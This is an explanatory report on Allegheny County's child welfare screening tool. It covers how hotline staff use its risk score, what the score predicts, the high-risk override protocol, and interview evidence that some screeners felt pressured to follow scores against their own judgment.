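# Pressure on child welfare screeners to follow algorithmic risk scores against their own judgment

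## How hotline staff use a risk score to screen reports of child abuse

US child protection agencies receive about four million calls a year about suspected abuse or neglect, concerning roughly a tenth of the country's children, according to *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with hundreds of the social workers who handle such calls. Those workers often have only minutes to decide which reports need an investigation. Some agencies now give them a risk score, a number from 1 to 20 that ranks a child's predicted chance of removal from home within two years. A computer calculates the score from records that public agencies already hold, and staff are free to disagree with it. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used such a score since August 2016, and its hotline is the best documented.

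A supervisor at that hotline described a kind of referral (a report of suspected abuse or neglect) for which the score tends to differ from the staff's judgment. Someone calls only because a 15- or 16-year-old has been skipping school. When the hotline worker runs the score, it is high because the county has records on the family from many public programs. In the supervisor's view, truancy "doesn't put a 15 or 16-year-old kid at high risk", and those records have no bearing on whether the kid goes to school. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) report this account in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, after spending about 37 hours watching and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. If the score is high enough, the county's software marks the referral for investigation, and a supervisor who thinks a visit is pointless has to override that decision.

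### From the call to the caseworker's visit

A referral reaches Allegheny County through the county's own hotline or through ChildLine, the state's, whose staff pass it on by email. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate all reports of abuse or severe neglect, starting within 24 hours. These made up 17% of the county's reports in 2015, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a collection of documents on how the county built and tested its tool. The remaining reports mostly allege neglect, and the county may choose whether to investigate them. Between April 2010 and May 2016, before the score existed, staff closed 52% of these discretionary referrals without an investigation. The computer generates a score for every referral, but staff use it, and can disagree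 with it, only when screening the discretionary ones.

The call screener, the hotline worker who takes the report, writes down the allegation and then works out who belongs on the referral: the child, any siblings, the parents, the alleged perpetrator and other adults living at the address. Their names go through the county's Data Warehouse, a database that links records from child welfare, mental health, drug treatment, homeless services and other agencies. The call screener runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), the model that produces the score, only after reading the allegation and the family's history. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) opens with a scene in which the score appears on a red, yellow and green thermometer. The call screener then recommends screening the referral in, which sends it for investigation,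 or screening it out, which closes it.

A screening supervisor makes the final decision. The supervisor receives the call screener's report, recommendation and score together, and may disagree with the recommendation, the score or both. If the report has too little detail, the supervisor can send it back and ask the screener to phone the caller again. In some cases, someone visits the child before the hotline decides, which is called a field screen. The rules the county adopted with the tool required a field screen when, for example, the allegations affected a child aged three or younger, or a family had reached its fourth referral in two years without an investigation.

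Hotline staff screen reports quickly. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported in April 2024 that they make more than 80 screening decisions a day. Kawakami and colleagues watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in a combined hour and a half, or a little over six minutes per decision.

A screened-in referral passes to a caseworker, usually in one of the county's regional offices. The caseworker visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, and may collect medical records. State law allows 60 days. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe what can follow: the caseworker and their supervisor may close the matter, or open a case, which can bring monitoring, voluntary or compulsory services and, often as a last resort, a court order removing the child. (Putnam-Hornstein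 and Vaithianathan also helped to build the AFST.)

Caseworkers never see the score. According to the department's 2024 report, this is because the score should not affect the caseworker's assessment or any later decision to open a case or remove a child. The precaution seems sensible, since a caseworker who knew that the model had predicted a removal might be quicker to seek one. But it also has the awkward result that the caseworker who visits the truant teenager knows the allegation but hasn't seen the score that led to the visit.

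### What the score predicts

The AFST estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of the report. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built it from nearly 77,000 referrals that the county received between 2010 and 2014. For each referral, the team had about 800 items of administrative data from the time of the call and knew what happened to the child afterward. The model gives each useful item a positive or negative weight based on its correlation with later removals. It then scores a new referral from 1 to 20 based on that referral's combination of items.

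The first version also predicted whether a screened-out child would be referred to the hotline again. Call screeners saw only the highest score that any child on the referral received on either prediction. The county dropped the re-referral prediction in December 2018 because, according to its methodology report, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), repeat referral was too weakly linked to serious abuse and neglect. For example, call screeners told Kawakami and colleagues about "retaliation reports," in which separated parents report each other again and again during a custody fight.

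Past referrals are still inputs, though, and they raise the score. So do a parent's or perpetrator's presence on the referral, a record of substance abuse treatment, and a child's involvement with juvenile probation. Infants and toddlers add more to the score than teenagers do. Public welfare records no longer count. The score uses the allegation only as a category, such as "Neglect" or "Caregiver Substance Abuse", which the call screener picks from a list.

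The risk score leaves out much of what a call screener hears on the phone. In one referral, staff thought the score was high mainly because it included the father's records. The call screener knew that the father was in jail and had no contact with the child, and the hotline overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described a visiting relative who sounded dangerous, and staff screened the referral in.

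A high score is also a weaker prediction of removal than it may seem. Allegheny's staff see a number, or a notice in its place, without a percentage. Douglas County, Colorado, which developed a similar tool with Vaithianathan's research center, did show the percentages. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports that a child there with the top score of 20 had a 35% chance of removal within two years, compared with less than 5% for a child with a score under 9. The scores do distinguish children at higher risk of removal from those at lower risk, but about two in three children with the top score were predicted to stay at home within that time.

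Hotline staff mostly ask whether the child is safe now, whereas the score predicts risk over the next two years. The county knew that staff focused on immediate safety when it chose the two-year period, and meant the score to compensate. In a 2018 interview quoted by Kawakami and colleagues, a deputy director complained that call screeners "want to focus on the immediate allegation, not the child's future risk". There is a decent case for the longer view, because a series of minor reports can show that a home is getting worse, and a screener with six minutes and one phone call may well miss that.

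Some staff rejected the idea anyway. One call screener pointed out that the agency's own involvement raises the risk of removal, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children". On this view, the score partly predicts what the agency will do, and a family it has often investigated will look dangerous for that reason alone. The county would presumably answer that removal requires a judge to find a serious threat to the child's safety. That makes removal a better marker of harm than another call to the hotline, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because judges only hear about families the agency brings to court.

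Other staff were willing to consider long-term risk but did not know how. Even if the teenager does have a one-in-three chance of entering foster care by 17 or 18, it is not obvious that a visit this week about missed school is the right response, or what the caseworker should look for.

### Missed children and needless investigations

A hotline can screen out a report about a child who is in danger (a false negative) or send a caseworker to a family that doesn't need one (a false positive).

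When screeners miss a child who is being abused or neglected, the harm continues until someone else calls the hotline, which often happens. Among children in referrals that Allegheny screened out between March 2010 and April 2014, 53% were referred again within two years and 5% had been placed in foster care, according to the department's 2019 collection. A very young child may die before anyone calls again. The vast majority of critical and fatal incidents happen to children six and under, according to the same document, and for years the county would not close a referral involving a child that young without a field screen.

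The harm of a needless investigation is less dramatic but much more common. A caseworker, a stranger with the power to start removal proceedings, comes to the house and asks about the children. The caseworker also interviews teachers and relatives, so they learn about the investigation, and the family may wait two months for the outcome. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research finding that Black children in the United States are 88% more likely than White children to go through an investigation.

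Since 2023, families in Allegheny have been able to get help such as transport, household goods or in-home support during an investigation, whereas previously the county had to open a case first. A supervisor who screens in a doubtful referral may therefore be giving the family access to practical help as well as subjecting it to scrutiny. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025) reports that 1,759 families received such help in the year to mid-2025, and that 78% of them never had a case opened. The county credits the early help for this, but it is hard to tell without a comparison group, because many of those investigations might have ended without a case anyway.

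Both kinds of error are hard to count. Of the children Allegheny screened in between 2010 and 2014, 13% were in a placement within two years. The other 87% of investigations were not all needless, since some will have uncovered real trouble and dealt with it. The county often argues for the AFST by citing the fact that, before the tool, staff screened out one in four of the highest-risk referrals and screened in almost half of the lowest-risk ones. "Highest-risk" here appears to mean highest by the model's own ranking. If so, these figures measure how often staff departed from a score they had not seen, and judging whether they were wrong to do so would require evidence about what happened to the children.

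### The rules in force in 2026

The AFST was still in use in October 2026. The county's web page at that date, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes staff using the score alongside their experience and clinical expertise, but gives no version number or thresholds. It describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". This is looser than the technical documents, which specify that the model predicts removal, because a child can be harmed without being removed.

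For the rules themselves, the best guide is the department's report of April 2024. It sets out three situations:

- **High-risk protocol.** The score is 18 to 20 and the household includes at least one child under 16. The call screener sees a notice instead of a number, and the software defaults to screening in.
- **Low-risk protocol.** The score is 1 to 12 and every child is seven or older. Again a notice replaces the number, and the software defaults to screening out.
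- **No protocol.** In every other case the call screener sees the number, and the software sets no default.

Supervisors can depart from either default, and the department says they regularly do. In this report, "override" means only screening out a referral that the high-risk protocol would screen in. Under these rules, a score of 19 triggers the protocol for a truant 15-year-old but not for a truant 16-year-old with no younger child in the household.

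The first version of the model ran from August 2016 to November 2018, and the second began in December 2018. A chart note in the 2024 report labels scores from July 2019 onward "AFST V3". Anyone judging a decision from 2026 should ask the department which version and thresholds applied that day.

### Deciding as a team in Colorado

Several Colorado counties, including Douglas and Larimer, use similar scores in a different process. In Douglas County, a group of caseworkers called a RED team ("read, evaluate, and direct") made the decision. Eiermann and colleagues studied transcripts of team meetings held soon after the county introduced its tool, covering 207 referrals. The team went through the family's history, read out the new report and discussed it, spending an average of about 12 minutes on each referral. The members opened the score only after they had reached a first view, and then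 made their decision. They had learned in training that no score required any particular action, although a supervisor could still reverse their decision on review. In one meeting, the team screened out a report of suspected neglect that had a score of 19. A caseworker reasoned that the child was not malnourished, had soap, "even if it's small pieces", and had eventually made it home from school. In Allegheny, the same score would ordinarily have put the referral under the high-risk protocol, and a single supervisor would have had to override the protocol to screen it out.

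### Trust, habit and pressure

When a call screener goes along with a high score, the county records the score and the screened-in referral, but not why the screener went along. Kawakami and colleagues argue that earlier research was too quick to explain reliance (how far a person's decision follows the score) by how much that person trusts the score.

Trust in the score is part of the explanation. All four supervisors interviewed, and some of the call screeners, said the score helped when they were unsure. One supervisor described a referral that seemed "iffy" until a high score settled the matter. A call screener hoped the score would check their own reaction to things like a dirty house, where it is easy to mistake a difference in values for a danger to the child.

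The role of habit is harder to establish. Staff told the researchers that they disagreed with the score less than they once had, partly because they had got used to it, and one said they followed it more "if you're in a hurry". *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions tracked the score more closely than those of senior colleagues who had done the job before the tool was introduced. Newer staff may do this out of habit, since they have no older way of working to fall back on, but they could equally trust the score more or feel less able to challenge it.

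Pressure is different from both. A person under pressure follows a score that they believe is wrong for the referral, because disagreeing would mean more paperwork, a manager's questions, or blame if the child later comes to harm. Some of Allegheny's staff say they have done this because managers watch how often they override. Pressure is the main concern here because the usual remedies for poor reliance don't address it. Better training might help a call screener who trusts the score too much or has stopped thinking about it, but it will do little for the supervisor who already thinks the truant teenager needs no visit and screens the referral in anyway. The override exists so that the supervisor can act on that judgment. When the supervisor doesn't use it, the family gets an investigation that nobody at the hotline thought it needed.

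## What screeners and supervisors report about pressure to agree with the score

The main evidence about pressure comes from two visits that Kawakami and colleagues made to Allegheny's hotline office in July 2021, when staff had been using the score for almost five years. They wanted to know how staff decide when to rely on the score and what staff would change about it. Staff mentioned managers, meetings and paperwork often enough that organizational pressure became one of the study's four main themes.

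### Who the researchers spoke to

The researchers spent about 37.5 hours with nine call screeners and four supervisors. They sat with all nine call screeners and two of the supervisors during ordinary shifts and asked them to think aloud as they made decisions. During those shifts, the call screeners took 32 calls, only seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and the two supervisors made 14 decisions. The researchers also interviewed all 13 people, for an average of about 47 minutes each.

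All four supervisors and four of the nine call screeners had held their jobs for at least five years. Seven of the 13 had done the same job without the score, so they could compare their work before and after it was introduced.

The setting could have skewed the answers in either direction. The county had given the researchers access and the interviews took place during working hours, so staff had reason to be careful about criticizing their managers. But staff who already disliked the tool might have welcomed the chance to complain. To protect participants, the researchers left the speaker's code off the most sensitive quotations, including most of those about management, so readers can't tell whether the strongest remarks come from most of the group or from two or three people. The study also describes pressure on "several" or "some" staff without giving a count.

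### Monthly meetings and an unspoken limit

The most direct pressure came from monthly meetings where an internal analytics team reviews how often staff override the high-risk protocol. Some staff had attended these meetings and others had only heard about them. One supervisor believed that "someone's watching to make sure that the majority" of high-risk referrals go to investigation.

Each override means that a family the model ranks among the most at risk will not get a visit, so a manager who never reviewed overrides would be negligent. Staff were troubled by not knowing how many overrides were too many. They could not say whether the analytics team had an acceptable rate in mind, but they believed they had exceeded it in some months. Kawakami and colleagues did not find a number either.

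A vague limit on overrides may well restrain people more than a published one. A supervisor who knows the limit is 30% and has overridden 10% of high-risk referrals this month can override the next one without worrying. If the supervisor knows only that someone seemed unhappy last month, the safe course is to screen the referral in.

Staff also feared being accused of ignoring the tool. In the fullest account, the speaker, evidently a supervisor, describes a referral with a high score, a minor allegation and no safety concerns. The call screener asks, "do I have to assign this?" The supervisor talks it through with them, "because you don't want to be accused of not using the tool", and mentions the analytics team's regular oversight.

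A supervisor who reads the score, weighs it against the allegation and overrides it has used the tool as the county says it wants. But if managers treat an override as a failure to use the tool, supervisors can prove they are using it only by agreeing with the score.

The call screener had good reason to ask, because the county has answered the question in different ways. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019), official policy is that the score "should never override the workers' clinical judgment". A footnote in the department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) explains that a flag for automatic screen-in makes investigation the default but not compulsory. Yet an older page on the department's website states that the allegations in calls with the highest scores "must be investigated".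 Staff also knew the category as "mandatory screen-in", which a new call screener could easily take literally.

Some staff who did not feel the pressure themselves assumed that it affected their colleagues. One call screener guessed that if a supervisor sided with the score over a screener's recommendation, it was to "align with directives from administration". This is weak evidence of what supervisors were thinking, but it suggests that the call screener believed management wanted agreement. A call screener who expects the supervisor to follow the score has little reason to argue for screening out. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), which draws on the same visits, quotes a call screener who said, "I have very limited power".

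Some call screeners and supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes agree with the score against their own best judgment. They were admitting to outsiders that they had recommended or approved investigations they thought unnecessary. This is a good reason to believe them, since people rarely make up such things about themselves.

### Explaining an override in writing

A supervisor who overrides the high-risk protocol has to write down why. The tool's designers meant this step to make people slow down and reflect, but staff found it tedious and saw no value in it. To avoid the extra work, they may sometimes have agreed with a score they thought was wrong. A supervisor with a queue of referrals has a reason to avoid having to write an explanation even if no manager ever reads it.

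Staff suspected that nobody did. The text box was also supposed to let them report scores that looked mistaken, but one supervisor complained that there was usually no sign anyone had considered the feedback, and felt that writing these "narratives" was a waste of time. Another participant said "there's no point".

When replies did come, staff often found them dismissive, and some found them hostile. "The input does not feel like a two-way street," one person said, adding that "we are told why we're wrong". The same person said that using the feedback function mostly led to someone "just explaining to you why the score is actually right". Some staff gave up sending feedback.

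To be fair to those replies, the score was probably often right in the sense that the model had calculated it correctly. In the truant teenager's case, an analyst can confirm that a score of 19 follows from the family's records. But the supervisor's complaint is that these records are irrelevant to the allegation, and checking the calculation doesn't address that.

Staff also found it hard to argue against a score because the county had deliberately told them little about how the model works. Administrators worried that staff would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Most staff could not say which records the model used or how much each one counted, and one call screener compared using the score to having "religious faith". When an analyst replied to a supervisor's override, the analyst could explain the score but the supervisor could only guess how the model had produced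 it.

Withholding the details did not entirely prevent manipulation. One participant, who believed that the choice of allegation categories affected the score, said they did not want "to go super crazy on allegations" if that would raise the score unfairly. Kawakami and colleagues do not connect this remark to the monthly meetings, but when a call screener keeps a score below the threshold, the supervisor does not need to override it and the analytics team has no override to count.

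### Complaints from caseworkers

Supervisors also felt pressure from caseworkers, who have to investigate every referral that the hotline screens in. One supervisor told the researchers that caseworkers had complained about high-risk referrals that the supervisor, under pressure from above, had screened in against their own judgment. The supervisor called the situation "tricky". Caseworkers see the allegation but not the score, so the supervisor could not easily explain why a thin allegation warranted a visit.

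The supervisor's account of caseworkers' complaints is among the more convincing parts of the study because it describes an effect that other people noticed. If supervisors had only complained about the meetings and kept deciding as before, caseworkers would have had nothing new to complain about. But the supervisor is the only source for this account. The researchers did not interview the caseworkers, who may complain about many investigations for reasons unrelated to the score.

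The researchers then watched the same supervisor screen out a referral with a score of 13, reasoning that caseworkers already had enough to do. The decision required no override because 13 was too low for the high-risk protocol. If supervisors often protect caseworkers in this way, pressure to investigate high scores could leave some families with mid-range scores without a visit they would otherwise have received. One decision isn't enough to establish how often that happens, and a manager who reviews only overrides would miss these cases.

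Staff worried more generally that following the score would produce far too many investigations. One call screener thought that if they followed it every time, the county would need "at least 50% more" caseworkers. Figures from Cheng and colleagues for August 2016 to May 2018 suggest a smaller increase. If the county had screened in every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else, it would have screened in about 29,500 children, counting a child once per referral, which is 7% more than the 27,600 it did screen in. The comparison is a little unfair to the call screener, because the researchers chose 15 partly to keep the total close to the real one. The call screener may also have assumed that staff would follow every high score and still screen in the low-scoring referrals that worried them.

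Several staff wished the tool would give them reasons they could pass on to the people affected by their decisions. The score alone did not help a supervisor facing an annoyed caseworker, especially because the caseworker was not allowed to see it.

### A changed recommendation

One call screener told the researchers, "[I] haven't had an instance where it caused me to change my recommendation." But while a researcher was watching, the same screener prepared to recommend screening out a referral, saw a high score and switched to screening in, explaining, "I have to recommend it."

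The call screener did not have to switch. The score was below the level for a mandatory screen-in, so the software had set no default and the analytics team would have had no override to discuss. The call screener may have misunderstood the rule, or expected the supervisor to side with the score anyway. Kawakami and colleagues connect the switch to the organizational pressure that other staff described, which seems the most likely explanation given the words "have to". If so, the pressure affected referrals that the high-risk protocol did not cover. The researchers do not report what the supervisor decided.

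This person was presumably sincere in saying that the score had never changed a recommendation, but was wrong, or soon became wrong. Other staff who said in interviews that the score did not affect them could have been mistaken in the same way.

Changing a recommendation after seeing the score does not by itself show pressure, though. *Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?* (Hurley, 2018) describes a call that Timothy Byrne, an Allegheny call screener, took in November 2016. A preschool teacher reported that a three-year-old had described a man bleeding and shaking on the floor of her home. The mother's boyfriend had died there of an overdose. The allegation fell short of the legal minimum for an investigation, and Byrne was skeptical. But the score was 19, and he and a supervisor screened the referral in.

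At first the visit seemed unnecessary. The children said they had no worries, there was food in the refrigerator, and the mother insisted she was off drugs. Two months later the caseworker learned that the mother had failed her last three drug tests, and a judge authorized the county to remove the children.

According to Hurley, Byrne would have needed hours to find all the family's records, and call screeners had an hour at most to decide. A screener who changes a recommendation because the model has used records they had no time to read is making good use of the score. But a manager reading the files could not distinguish Byrne's decision from that of the call screener who felt obliged to agree, because both would appear as a high score followed by a screen-in. Hurley's account is one story, from a journalist to whom the county had given unusual access, and it doesn't show how often a high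 score is worth following.

### Less argument and less disagreement

Staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they criticized the score among themselves less often than before and had become less likely to disagree with it. This was partly habit, but they had also come to believe that their feedback would not improve the tool and that managers might look down on disagreement.

Hotline staff still talked about the score. They worked in tightly packed cubicles where they could all hear one another, and call screeners made a game of guessing the score before they ran it. Supervisors still consulted each other when a score of 19 did not seem to match anything in the allegations. But staff less often discussed the tool as something that might be wrong and that someone might fix.

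The county had also made changes that could have reduced disagreement. In January 2018, Hurley reported that call screeners and supervisors would get less discretion to override the tool. Late that year, the county replaced the model's first version, which had relied partly on repeat referrals. Many staff considered these a poor sign of danger. Staff who disagreed less in 2021 may therefore have been responding to a somewhat better model or a stricter rule, as well as to discouragement. The interviews can't separate these causes. They also don't include override rates for different years, so the evidence that disagreement declined comes from people's memories.

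Staff may override the score less often and stop complaining about it because they have learned to trust the tool, or because they no longer expect anyone to listen. A manager could easily assume the first reason when the second is true.

### Staff who say the score hardly matters

Most of the staff said the score played only a minor part in their decisions. One call screener described it as not "much more than a nudge in one direction or the other". Another often agreed with it but said, "I decide whatever I think." A third hated it and thought it should have no role.

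Cheng and colleagues heard much the same from these staff. One supervisor said that, according to the computer, a family with a score of 16 would need an investigation, "and we're not doing that". The researchers also watched a call screener who wanted to screen out a referral with a score of 20, the highest possible. The child was already in custody after a juvenile case, so the screener thought there was no use in investigating the family.

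Others welcomed the score, especially when they were unsure what to do. One call screener felt screening decisions had become a little more consistent since the tool was introduced. Scores between about 10 and 14 were the least useful, and staff generally ignored them.

These accounts are compatible with the reports of pressure, which staff described feeling mainly when a referral had a very high score and a minor allegation. The same supervisor could ignore a 16, welcome help with an uncertain referral and still hesitate to override a 19. Such scores were not rare. Cheng and colleagues report that 29.3% of the children in discretionary referrals had a mandatory screen-in flag between August 2016 and May 2018.

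Supervisors screened out 21.0% of the flagged children in those years, according to the same study. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports a lower rate of agreement, 61% of flagged referrals between December 2016 and November 2018. The figures may differ partly because one counts children and the other counts referrals, but by either count supervisors routinely overrode the protocol.

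That is decent evidence that staff did not obey the score blindly in the tool's first two years. It is much weaker evidence about 2021, because it comes from before the interviews and mostly from before the county replaced the first model. No override rate could show on its own whether staff felt pressure to agree, because a supervisor who overrode four flags out of ten may have wanted to override six.

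### How much weight the interviews can bear

It seems safe to conclude that some staff at this hotline in 2021 felt pressure to agree with high scores and sometimes gave in to it. Call screeners and supervisors both reported the pressure, some admitted acting on it, and the researchers saw one recommendation change in a way consistent with it.

The study did not measure how many decisions changed, so it cannot show how common this was. Measuring that would require knowing what each person would have decided without the score, for far more than the seven recommendations and 14 supervisor decisions that the researchers observed. The interviews do not rule out either a handful of needless investigations a year due to pressure or several hundred.

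The evidence is also narrower than the number of publications suggests. *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) mentions organizational pressure among the difficulties staff faced, and Cheng and colleagues describe a call screener's lack of power. But both studies draw on the same two visits to the same office, so they add detail but shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

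The biggest gap is that the researchers interviewed only the people who felt watched, not the analytics team. Members of that team might have said that they had no limit on overrides in mind and discussed overrides only to find faults in the model. The limit could therefore be a misunderstanding. A supervisor who wrongly believes in it will still send a caseworker to the family, but whoever runs the hotline could easily correct the mistake.

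### Earlier accounts

The county and its critics were arguing about overrides well before 2021. Virginia Eubanks spent a year reporting on the tool for *Automating Inequality* (2018), with the county's cooperation. Kawakami and colleagues found that staff who worked with the score learned to predict it fairly well, and they credit Eubanks's book with an earlier version of this finding.

When *Wired* published an excerpt in January 2018, the county objected to the statement that a high enough score "automatically triggers an investigation". Eubanks (2018) replied that an investigation is automatic if it goes ahead unless a supervisor steps in. Both were describing the same procedure, but the county emphasized the supervisor's right to override and Eubanks what happens when nobody uses it. The later interviews make Eubanks' point look stronger, because the right to override protects families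 only if supervisors feel free to use it.

An override shows only that a supervisor disagreed with the score, and the supervisor may have been wrong. By Eubanks' account, the county had acknowledged that 30% of the highest-risk referrals did not go forward, which Eubanks took as a sign that the tool had an unacceptable error rate. The figure does not establish that, and a manager could not take it as proof that staff were not using the tool, either.

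Hurley's article gives a rare view from management. Erin Dalton, who then headed the county's data analysis office, told Hurley that the call screeners had "a very strong, dug-in culture". She said of their approach to decisions, "They call it clinical decision-making. I call it someone's opinion." Three years later, staff complained that managers discounted their expertise, and Dalton's remarks suggest that the complaint had a basis.

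Dalton had reason to want change and to ask whether a computer could do better. Between 2010 and 2014, the hotline received 18 calls about children who were later killed or gravely injured through parental maltreatment, and staff screened out eight of them. This doesn't show whether the score would have caught those eight cases, but it helps explain why managers might worry about a month with many overrides.

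Evaluators also interviewed call screening staff in 2016 and later ran follow-up surveys of call screeners, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019). In an official survey that Cheng and colleagues cite, staff had only lukewarm confidence in the score because they thought it could not account for individual circumstances.

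### The county's reply

Most of the county's public replies describe what it intends the tool to do. In 2022, after the Associated Press published an article on the tool and racial disparities, the county said it had always intended the tool to support staff decisions, according to Marketplace's *Should an algorithm play a role in child welfare decisions*. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page also describes the tool as supporting professional judgment without replacing it. The staff who felt pressure could agree with these statements, because their complaint was about what happened in the office when they used their judgment and it differed from the score.

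The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) came closer to answering them in its April review of research on the tool. It acknowledged that some call screeners had felt pressured to follow the score, that some were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing, and that they felt the county had discounted their feedback. Its evidence for these points still came from the July 2021 interviews.

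The department then treated the problem largely as one of perception and trust. It discussed the staff's experiences alongside other skeptical reactions to the tool, and aimed to reduce "concerns that may be unfounded". It also concluded that staff trusted the tool less because they felt pressured and knew little about the model. That may be true, but the department missed the more worrying finding that people who did not trust the score had followed it anyway. It concluded that the tool had been used prudently, "without overriding human participation".

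It proposed remedies that fit its diagnosis: a training module for new staff, a clearer way of presenting risk, and tailored feedback to call screeners on when their overrides might "improve or weaken performance". The training could help, since staff had said they wanted to understand the model. The feedback could too, if it covered what happened to the children afterward and included cases where the supervisor had been right. But supervisors who already think someone is counting overrides may take it as more counting. Feedback only on overrides would also miss staff who reluctantly agreed with the score, so any needless investigations that followed would never come up for discussion.

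The review does not mention the monthly meetings or clarify for staff whether there is a limit on overrides. Management could have told them in one sentence, by giving the limit or saying there wasn't one.

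## Writing the rule for overriding a high score

Managers can discourage overrides under almost any rule, but some rules make it easier. If a high score leads to an investigation unless a supervisor objects in writing, managers have a list of objections to review each month. Showing staff the score without a default decision produces no such list, because nobody has to object.

An agency that adopts a risk score must decide who sees the score, whether staff judge the referral before seeing it, whether a high score sets a default decision, who may override that default and what that person must write down. Allegheny County has made all of these decisions, changed some of them and published many of its reasons.

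### Who sees the score

Allegheny County keeps the score from judges as well as caseworkers. Call screening staff had three hours of training before the 2016 launch, and according to the county's Department of Human Services, trainers told them not to share scores with workers who might investigate the referral.

The restriction gives supervisors some freedom, because a supervisor who screens out a referral with a score of 20 will never have to defend that decision to a caseworker or judge who knows the score. It also keeps the caseworker's opinion of a family independent of the score, which helps an agency check whether the score or the supervisor was right.

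In 2019 the county was considering relaxing the restriction. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), a public guide to the tool, the department believed the restriction had been right at first but that "far too many high-risk cases" still went without services or got the wrong priority. It planned to consider showing the score to the managers and supervisors who oversee investigations, using it to pick cases for quality reviews, and replacing the state-required risk assessment with it. Caseworkers still did not see the score in 2024.

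### Judging the referral before seeing the score

Allegheny's call screeners rate the child's risk and safety from the call and the records before they run the tool. Hornby Zeller Associates, a consulting firm, studied the launch in a process evaluation that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services later published. At launch, the software locked the ratings once the screener viewed the score. One staff member wanted the lock removed so that people could adjust their recommendations later.

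There is a good case for keeping the lock, because it preserves what the screener thought before seeing the score. Without that record, nobody can tell afterward whether a screener agreed with a high score or gave in to it. But the lock covers only the ratings. The screener sees the score before recommending whether to screen the referral in or out, and the supervisor receives the score with the rest of the information. Douglas County's RED teams came closer to an independent judgment because they formed a first view of the whole referral before opening the score.

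Staff who judge first may ignore the score. Three call screeners told Hornby Zeller that they didn't use it because they had already formed their recommendation. An administrator who paid for the tool to change decisions would find that frustrating.

A first judgment can also go wrong if the score arrives too late to correct it. In late 2017 the hotline was short of staff and had more calls than usual, so screeners began sorting referrals into three piles (serious, possibly serious and probably not serious) before searching the records or running the tool. Some referrals in the last pile were later found to have high scores, sometimes after a week or two. The department admitted that it was "lucky to catch the issue at all". It brought in extra help and began to monitor how long each referral waited for a score. Staff should therefore form a view before they see the score, but they need the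 score the same day.

### Setting the default and its threshold

The first version of the tool flagged a referral as a "mandatory screen-in" if any child on it scored 18 or more for the risk of removal from home. The designers chose that threshold to capture as many children as possible who had died or nearly died from abuse or neglect. Of the 123 referrals they had involving such children, 60 (49%) fell into the flagged group, which made up 24% of all referrals.

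That is about twice what chance would produce, but half of these referrals still fell below the threshold. A lower threshold would have captured more of them but also sent caseworkers to many more families. Only 18 of the 123 referrals involved a death or injury more than 50 days after the call, late enough that an investigation might have prevented it. The designers treated the rest only as a sign that a family was at high risk.

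The rule applies to scores of 18 to 20. About 5% of children receive each score on the scale, so about 15% fall in that range. The rule came to cover nearly a quarter of referrals because a referral takes the score of its highest-scoring child, and a family with several children has several chances to reach 18.

The county rewrote the rule for the second version. The screen displayed "High-Risk Protocol" instead of "mandatory screen-in", and this notice replaced the number. The threshold stayed at 18, but the referral also had to include a child under 16, according to the notice and the public guide from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The table of rules in the department's methodology report gives the age as "16 years or younger". If the youngest child at home is 16, whether the supervisor has to write an override depends on which wording applies, so an agency should settle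 such details before staff have to guess.

The second version also had a matching rule for low scores. If the score was under 11 and every child was at least 12, the default was to screen out, which applied to only 4% of referrals. In October 2019 the county changed which children the low-risk protocol covered, and by 2024 the protocol had expanded to its present coverage. It makes sense that one younger child is enough to bring a family under the high-risk protocol, while the software suggests closing a referral only if every child is old enough.

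A low default also changes the freedom to disagree, probably in a way staff like. A call screener who closes a referral with a score of 5 can point to the agency's rule if something later goes wrong. But the methodology report's table requires written documentation only for overriding the high-risk protocol. If supervisors followed that table, they had to do extra paperwork only when their override kept a caseworker away from a family.

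### Why the county made overrides take effort

The department described both protocols as "nudges", and said it had adopted them because it feared the score would have "too much power in decision-making". A default gives a score more power than a bare number would, but the county was comparing the default with a binding rule. The default let supervisors override the score in writing, which a binding rule would not have allowed, and having to explain an override would make it harder to dismiss a high score without thinking.

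By April 2019 the department was disappointed that the nudges had produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model", and it was considering "a stronger approach" for very high and very low scores. Staff who suspected that management wanted more agreement with the model were therefore right, at least in 2019.

The same passage gives the department's best explanation for why supervisors overrode high scores so often. Many of the flagged children were older, and call screening staff did not feel that the allegations were abuse or neglect. The scores were high, as in the example of the truant teenager, because the families had long histories with child protection and other services.

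The department thought that the staff's judgment about these children and the score were each at least partly right. Hospital data showed that children with high scores were more likely to be injured, including through self-harm. Of children with a score of 20 under the first model, 0.65% had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03% of children with a score of 1, a 21-fold difference. The department concluded that it should look for ways to divert these teenagers from child welfare to services that suited them better.

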